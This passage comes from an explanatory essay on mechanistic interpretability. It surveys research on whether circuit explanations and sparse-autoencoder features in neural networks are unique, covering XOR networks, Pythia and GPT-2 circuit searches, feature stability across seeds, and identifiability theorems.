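The evidence for cosets was strong. In 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, the vast majority of neurons received almost exactly the same input from every permutation in a coset. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of the input from one of the two permutations, the codes no longer canceled and accuracy fell to 0%, but when they reversed both signs, accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron was 0 only for a match. This made the networks' already tiny average error much smaller, which the matrix account gives no reason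 to expect.

Much of the other evidence fits both accounts. Chughtai's team found that the network's scores correlate with the traces in their formula, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can produce the same correlation. Stander's team also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which uses a single number to record whether a permutation is even or odd.

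Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then examined both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found extra structure, called part of it a ρ-set circuit, and used formal proofs to check their description. Later papers still describe these networks in terms of representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that networks trained on such tasks use representations, and that which ones they use varies with the random seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how training produces these representations.

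This dispute is partly about vocabulary, because a function that is constant on cosets can also be written in terms of representations. But whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices is a factual question, and the experiments with signs and absolute values are relevant to it. Both accounts fit the early evidence, and the later evidence favored one, so this looks like ordinary underdetermination.

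### Counting every explanation of one XOR network

Two teams can compare only the explanations they happen to think of. Méloux and colleagues avoid this limit by searching systematically. Their main example is a network that had learned XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they tested every part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR. For each part they kept, they listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's values. Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR, looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps, and tested each assignment with interchange interventions.

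| search | requirement | number found |
|---|---|---|
| circuits | the part computes XOR with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| interpretations of those circuits | every neuron's values fit a logic gate | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| mappings for two algorithms | every interchange intervention gives the predicted output | 159, with some for each algorithm |

The mappings in the last row are "minimal", which means that the researchers had already filtered out redundant versions of them.

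A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how a circuit can have so many interpretations. Its activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. To read it as a logic gate, we have to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, the activation is above it unless both inputs are on, so the neuron computes "not both". With a cutoff of 0.321, the activation is above it only when both inputs are off, so the neuron computes "neither". The choice affects which gates could fit the later neurons. The circuit containing this neuron has only five neurons in its hidden and output layers, but it has 24 interpretations.

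Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers. Increasing it from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, then leveled off. This is what we would expect if computing more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity, and it gives some hope that large models, which perform many tasks, also have fewer explanations.

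Training networks to a very low error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit them. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

The largest network in the study classified MNIST images of handwritten digits as zeros or ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three. The researchers couldn't list all of its circuits, so they searched only the small final part, where they found 3,209. Any working circuit in the first part can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits if it has any. This shows that realistic inputs don't remove the problem, but it is little evidence about the effect of network size, because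 the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

### What inflates and deflates the counts

The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because the network has only 18 connections, so the count doesn't mean that the network has 85 separate ways of computing XOR. If six of those connections make no difference to the answers, we can keep or drop each one, and one working circuit becomes 2⁶ = 64. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, so the number of possible selections of connections grows about a billionfold. The median number of explanations grew about 24,000-fold in the search that started from circuits.

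Duplicated parts also inflate the count. In the network with two identical pathways, each pathway counts as a complete circuit. Removing the rest of the network makes this worse, because it tests whether a part can do the job alone, which the part may not do in the intact network. But removal can also hide circuits. If a neuron always outputs roughly the same number, a circuit without it may fail only because that number is missing, and would work if the researcher supplied the neuron's average value.

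Some of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues counted are very similar. In the network with the "not both" neuron, only four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange interventions. One was "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another was "not ((A and B) or neither)", which uses the same neurons for the same comparisons but with the opposite answer at each step. The remaining two add a redundant check. All four formulas check whether at least one input is on and whether both are. None computes "A and not B", as the other XOR algorithm from the first section does. The interventions therefore ruled out every substantially different algorithm.

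The other method gives 114,230 interpretations of this network. It is less strict because it uses the neurons' values in ordinary runs. "Not both" and "neither" both correctly describe such a neuron, just as "and" and "or" both correctly described Shagrir's electrical gate. Only an intervention can show which distinction the rest of the network uses.

Other choices make the counts too low. In the search that started from circuits, each gate had to fit a single neuron, although trained networks often spread one step of a computation over several. The researchers didn't try rotated directions like those that distributed alignment search finds. When they compared networks of different widths, they left out circuits that kept most of the network, because there were too many to check. So the totals are higher than the number of distinct mechanisms but don't include everything that meets the criteria.

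### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search repeatedly and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models of between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target.

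The researchers used five kinds of prompt. In four of them, the words were all about equally common, with a different level of frequency for each kind. The fifth mixed the levels. They searched for a circuit three times in each of five models with each kind of prompt, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the model's prediction.

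Circuits from different word-frequency levels looked different. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different levels had an average overlap of about 0.37, the same as two circuits of 100 connections that share 54 (54 ÷ 146). But repeating the search at the same level gave an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

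To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared at every level and added those found at only one. In the largest model, these seemingly specialized connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points at that level and by almost as much, 73 points, at the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Only about 1% of the seemingly specialized connections appeared in all three searches. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds of prompt achieved almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

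The attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, as in the "ABABA" example at the start, were mostly in the shared part. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the model has one mechanism with many interchangeable connections and that each search keeps a different selection of them. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

The main result is much more convincing because they also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms. They trained small models to copy a word after one cue and give a memorized answer after another, and confirmed in six of them that the two rules used different components. Adding the connections found for one rule didn't help with the other. The connections found for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule.

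Another of their tests is weak evidence about which mechanism the models use. They made interchange interventions between prompts from different frequency levels, and in the four larger models the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But the interventions worked best in the last quarter of the layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. If so, the intervention would copy that answer across and succeed regardless of the mechanism that produced it.

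The amount of disagreement also depends on how researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete. For the part shared by all five kinds of prompt, keeping these connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Thousands of ways to run the same analysis

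Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their search settings fixed for each model, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings while keeping the model and task fixed. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts documenting the same AI system for a regulator would file the same explanation. The study responds to Lan and colleagues' call for auditing standards. They described a case, apparently the one about permutations, in which two papers conflicted and, according to a third, both were partly correct but not comparable.

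Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the task about Mary, John and the milk. The study combined published options for seven choices, such as how to score connections, what to replace them with and how to measure success. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's rules. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread.

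Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, in 41.1% of cases, was that the circuit was mainly in the early layers and widely spread. The second most common, in 28.5%, was that it was mainly in the late layers and involved few components. Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory. They would be if each were meant to describe the whole mechanism, but a small circuit may include only the last steps of a longer process.

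Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, but random selections that large also produced a single statement, so this agreement isn't much of a success. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones, so the searches do find something about the model.

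### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale's paper replies directly to Bayat Makou and colleagues. If different circuits were just different selections from one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two circuits are right and wrong on the same prompts, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. The paper concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

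Bayat Makou and colleagues reported a much higher agreement of 78–93% in their four larger models. But their circuits were also more accurate, and accurate circuits agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. The last column of this table applies the same formula to both studies:

| circuits | average accuracy | observed agreement | agreement if errors are unrelated |
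|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale, least accurate | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| Mahale, most accurate | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, four larger models | 88–96% | 78–93% | 79–92% |

On this measure, the two studies may not disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits could also have a kappa near 0, because the circuits agree about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues count circuits as doing the same job if they remain accurate on each other's prompts and their distinctive connections help equally everywhere. Mahale also requires them to make the same mistakes. Two circuits could share a mechanism but fail on different prompts only because each lacks a few different connections.

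The quality of the circuits also matters, because two circuits that hardly capture the behavior are not rival explanations of how the model succeeds. Half of Mahale's circuits had 200 or fewer of the 32,491 connections, and about a third had only ten. The least accurate were right 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance if guessing between the two names is right half the time. Mahale's search methods may partly explain the low accuracy, since they belong to a family that estimates the effect of each connection separately. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method from this family on the larger Pythia models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while their own circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

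The tasks could also explain part of the difference. Copying a word may depend on one main mechanism, while earlier research on GPT-2 Small found backup components for the task with Mary and John. Definitions and circuit quality probably explain more, but confirming this would require a further experiment. Researchers could take Mahale's most accurate circuits and test whether the connections found under one setting also help the circuits found under another.

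Mahale's practical point still holds. A regulator who is told "early layers" needs to know whether another reasonable setting would have given "late layers", even if both circuits belong to the same mechanism.

### Groups of neurons that change an answer

In an experiment from Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how many neurons such a change needs. The study used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because a group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

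The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

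Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition can produce these subsets without two separate mechanisms. Suppose the model scores "Scar" 3.5 points above "Simba", and each of the 12 neurons can reduce this lead by 1 point. Then any four neurons can change the answer. There are 495 ways to choose four, and 17,325 pairs of choices with no neuron in common. If the lead is 7.5 points, it takes eight neurons. There are also 495 ways to choose eight, but any two choices must overlap because there are only 12 neurons. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs.

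The data fit this description fairly well. Adding up the neurons' separate effects, with a correction for their overall size, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a large lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

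Another experiment shows that setting neurons to zero can mislead researchers about what those neurons do. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they supplied something the model needed without carrying information about a particular city. A researcher who had only set them to zero might have concluded that they were the circuit for knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

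Larger alternatives may still exist. Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for one task in large language models, each small and faithful to the model's behavior.

### Deciding when two algorithms are the same

To tell different algorithms from rewordings of the same one, researchers need a definition of when two algorithms are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" should be equivalent to "not ((A and B) or neither)", since a researcher can turn one into the other by reversing the meaning of each intermediate value. "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" should not be equivalent to either, because each of the two hand-built XOR networks fits only one of the two main algorithms.

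This definition would merge many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because one network can implement two algorithms that are not equivalent. The definition also depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues showed that with unrestricted maps, very different algorithms can have almost the same implementations.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva designed an approximate test for two networks, which doesn't require anyone to know their algorithms. The researcher makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behavior, then compares the activations. If the networks run different algorithms, each should be more similar to its own variant than to the other network. If they run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. With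 n variants of each network, there are 2n comparisons. If s is the number in which a network was closer to its own variant, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With 100 variants of each, the score is 1 if s is 100, and 0 if s is 200.

They tried this on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The test therefore seems to detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

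Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits on the task with Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier research but isn't fully independent of it, because Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components outside the circuits identified in that research. If each model has many possible circuits, choosing different ones could produce different variants and perhaps a different score.

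### From many explanations to no right answer

How many explanations fit a network depends on which candidates are considered and which test they must pass. If several incompatible candidates pass, the choice between them is at least underdetermined. For GPT-2 and Pythia, this may be only because researchers have tried a small share of the possible experiments. The dispute about permutations shows that an experiment nobody had thought of can separate two explanations that had seemed equally good.

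The XOR networks have known weights and only four standard inputs, so if two conflicting algorithms pass every interchange intervention, more data of the same kind won't help. The disagreement would then be about what it takes for a network to run an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also report that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

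Establishing indeterminacy would require showing that two explanations really conflict and that no fact about the network or its surroundings, including facts that today's tests ignore, favors either one. One such pair would be better evidence than 45,543 interpretations, most of which might be variants of a few mechanisms. Finding only one explanation wouldn't prove it right, either. A few of Méloux and colleagues' networks had exactly one minimal mapping, but the search didn't include rotated directions, one of which might have fitted a different algorithm.

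## Whether the features found in a network are unique

The circuit searches in the last section started from a network's own neurons and connections. Many researchers start instead from features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder. They then need to know whether another sparse autoencoder would have found the same features in the same activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

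Let x be the list of activations in one layer of a language model. A sparse autoencoder processes it in two steps:

- f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, called the encoder, turns x into a longer list f, which gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of the original activations. Training adjusts both steps to reduce a loss. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form, and a common version is

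L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term measures the error in the copy, and the second penalizes using many features or strong ones. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. The popular TopK version drops this penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size and the value of λ or k, and a random seed sets the starting weights. None of these changes the language model, so if the features depend on them, a list of features partly reflects the tool used to find them.

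### Two dictionaries for one color wheel

Suppose a network stores the hue of a light in two units, as a point on a circle of radius 1. Red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. One dictionary has features for red, green and blue, and another has features for yellow, cyan and magenta. Red is the point (1, 0) and green is (−0.5, 0.87), so their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which is yellow.

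| hue | first dictionary | second dictionary | sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 × red | 1 × yellow + 1 × magenta | 1 and 2 |
| orange (30 degrees) | 1.15 × red + 0.58 × green | 1.15 × yellow + 0.58 × magenta | 1.73 and 1.73 |
| yellow | 1 × red + 1 × green | 1 × yellow | 2 and 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every hue exactly and use at most two features at a time. If all hues are equally common, the average penalty is also the same, so the loss does not favor either dictionary. If most of the lights were pure red, green or blue, the first dictionary would have the lower penalty.

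Researchers usually compare two features by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A common rule counts them as the same feature if the similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Each color in one dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbors in the other, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. By this rule the two dictionaries have no features in common, even though they describe the same circle equally well.

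### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other autoencoder to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

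Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared for one layer of Pythia-160M, and only 30% of 131,000 were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK dictionaries of about 16,000 features on another part of Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. However, they chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results and compared only the decoder directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences like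 these make it hard to draw general conclusions.

The most thorough test of seeds is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The results also depended on the type of sparse autoencoder:

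| type | average number of active features | share of variance rebuilt | stable | unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a cutoff for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations almost as well as TopK ones but have about a third as many unstable features, so some of the instability comes from the autoencoder rather than the network.

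The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of the text on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and usually responded to things like punctuation or word fragments. Removing unstable features damaged the copy and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

But the unstable features in different dictionaries covered much the same region of the activation space and divided it up differently, so they weren't just random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the color wheel, runs can recover the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature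 in GPT-2.

### Making features more stable

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 experiment, but the share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reproduced the activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features.

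Pooling requires many training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear. Using six simple measurements, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single measurement was how close a feature was to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

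A crowded feature could also pass the test by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched features were active. They found a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, which is good evidence that the matches were real. But stability varied greatly with k. In Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable when k was 64, but only 3% were when k was 256. Most features at k = 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

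Stability also can't be the only goal, because researchers could get perfectly stable features by using the same seed every time without learning anything new about the network.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. In one of their examples, with three colors and three shapes, a dictionary can have six features, one for each color and each shape, or nine, one for each combination.

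Suppose all the color and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The smaller dictionary rebuilds a blue square from "blue" and "square", each with strength 1, for a total of 2. The larger one uses a single "blue square" feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the square exactly, so if λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and about 0.14. The penalty therefore favors the nine combinations, even if the network stores color and shape separately.

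Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then added features from the larger dictionaries to the smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the layer's activations had supplied information the dictionary lacked, while one that made the reconstruction worse mostly repeated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure".

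They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the original feature's description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature was probably more than a combination of those parts.

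A dictionary with 36 features could give each one a 10-degree slice of the color wheel, while three features can cover the whole wheel by combining. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that sparse autoencoders can capture a curved concept either way.

### Testing the labels

Researchers can disagree about a feature's label even when two dictionaries both contain that feature. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a neuron in BERT that seemed to stand for different concepts depending on which dataset they searched for the sentences that activated it most. Each dataset covered only a small part of English, so a label that fitted the top sentences from one dataset could be wrong for other text.

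A better test is whether the label predicts when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. A language model used the label to judge which passages activated the feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more dictionaries tended to have better labels, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. For example, the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.87, although the feature's similarity to its assigned counterpart in another dictionary was only 0.10.

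As with the deception monitor, the score depends heavily on the choice of test texts, especially the inactive passages. Suppose a feature is active only for text about rabbits but is labeled "animals". The label correctly predicts all 100 active passages. If five of the 100 inactive passages mention animals, the label is correct for 195 of 200 passages, or 97.5%. If the inactive passages are all about hamsters and horses, the score is 50%.

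A feature isn't necessarily important to the network just because its label predicts well. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but their labels could still get high scores.

Song and colleagues compared the labels of matched features from two runs. A language model rated the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for feature pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar feature pairs. This shows that when two runs find the same direction, automatic labeling usually describes it the same way. It doesn't show that the description is right, because the labeling program could make the same mistake both times.

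### When a dictionary is unique

The strongest case for determinate features comes from a theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011). The theorem assumes that a fixed dictionary produced the data, using at most k features for each example, and that two different combinations of at most k features never give the same result (the spark condition). Given enough suitable examples, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, using at most k features for each example, must then be the same as the original except for the order and scale of its features.

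In the color wheel example, if the network sees only pure red, green and blue lights, each light needs only one feature, and one example of each color determines the dictionary. If it sees all hues, some lights need two features, and the spark condition fails because the theorem allows negative strengths, which makes yellow both "red plus green" and "minus blue". *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly proves that a sparse autoencoder can recover the true features when they are so sparse that hardly any two are active together.

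Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary toward meeting these conditions. In a test with 16 known features, three active at a time, TopK training recovered the true dictionary with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard sparse autoencoder. The dictionary also has to be the right size. When they used 160 features for data with only 80, dictionaries from different runs matched the true features well (0.95) but each other less well (0.77), because the runs used the spare features differently.

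For real models, nobody knows whether a true dictionary exists or what size it would be. The theorem also requires exact copies, and the copies in practice are imperfect. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's main theorem uses about 10³⁶³ examples to guarantee uniqueness, and their version with random examples needs more than 10¹⁸⁰. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

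Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that even two runs that find the same dictionary may use it differently. For example, a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" can reconstruct a blue square in two ways. They prove that the dictionary and its use are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small, features that are active on the same or paired inputs are nearly at right angles, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths.

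They then changed the sparse autoencoder to meet these conditions more closely. One change allowed negative strengths. Another version added a penalty for overlapping features and a more powerful encoder. They compared pairs of runs by the similarity of matched features and by the overlap between the features active on each input:

| version | similarity, artificial data | overlap, artificial data | similarity, Pythia-160M | overlap, Pythia-160M |
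|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| with negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| with all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The version with all three changes was almost perfect on artificial data but the least stable on Pythia. With 40 active features, an overlap of 0.38 means two runs share about 22. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is that training doesn't find the best solution. Allowing negative strengths made the features more stable on Pythia but the copy slightly worse.

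### When two models must have related representations

Another group of theorems compares whole language models. Let f(x) be a model's final list of activations for a text x, and g(y) its list of output weights for a possible next token y. The model calculates the probability of y from their weighted sum, f(x)·g(y), and for any two tokens y and z

log p(y | x) − log p(z | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(z))

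If two models give exactly the same probabilities, each pair of tokens gives one equation linking the two models' activations. If each model's activations are a list of d numbers, and the output weights are varied enough to give d independent equations, we can solve for one model's activations as weighted sums of the other's. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gave an early version of this proof. The proof assumes a diversity condition, which requires both the activations and the differences between output weights to span all d dimensions.

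*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models of different widths that don't meet the diversity condition. For these models, only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities have to be linearly related. Under further conditions, some linear properties hold in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. One such property is that a weighted sum of the activations can show how the model would answer a question about the text, such as whether it is in English.

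Large models may well meet the diversity condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in its activations. The requirement of identical outputs is much harder to meet. Two models would satisfy it if both matched the true probabilities of text exactly, but Marconato and colleagues explain that models of this kind cannot do this, because they give every text a nonzero probability and some texts never occur.

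Two networks can have nearly identical outputs and still represent their inputs differently. Suppose two image classifiers both give a photograph of a cat a 99.99% probability of being a cat, but one gives most of the remaining 0.01% to "dog" and the other gives it to "truck". The first may place cats near dogs in its activations, while the second may place them near trucks. Nielsen and colleagues proved that such differences can remain however close the outputs become by the usual measure, and they found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also proved that networks must have similar representations if their outputs are close enough by a stricter measure. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, which suggests that large models may have similar representations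 too.

Even if two language models met every condition, the theorem would apply only to their final activations, which could still differ by any invertible linear transformation. We could therefore conclude that both models contained the same color wheel, but not whether to describe it with red, green and blue or with yellow, cyan and magenta.

### Noise, grain and conflict

Features are most clearly noise from the method when they appear in one run, disappear with more training, and make little difference to the model when researchers remove them. But a feature that fails to reappear may instead belong to a plane that every run recovers with different axes. Averaging more runs won't show which axes are right, because there may be no right ones.

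The same activations can be accurately described as one feature, "blue square", or as two, "blue" and "square". To test whether the network treats the combination as a unit, researchers could add the blue direction, the square direction, and then both, and measure the effect on the output each time. If the effect of both is the sum of the separate effects, "blue square" is probably only a convenient shorthand. If the network outputs an alarm for blue squares but not for other blue things or other squares, some later step depends on the combination.

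Unlike dictionaries of different sizes, labels for the same feature can conflict. "Animals" and "rabbits" lead to different predictions about a passage on hamsters, so a test can show that at least one label is wrong. But training more sparse autoencoders won't settle the earlier dispute over whether a rabbit feature is about the animal or what people say about it, because the dispute would remain even if all 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries contained exactly the same feature.
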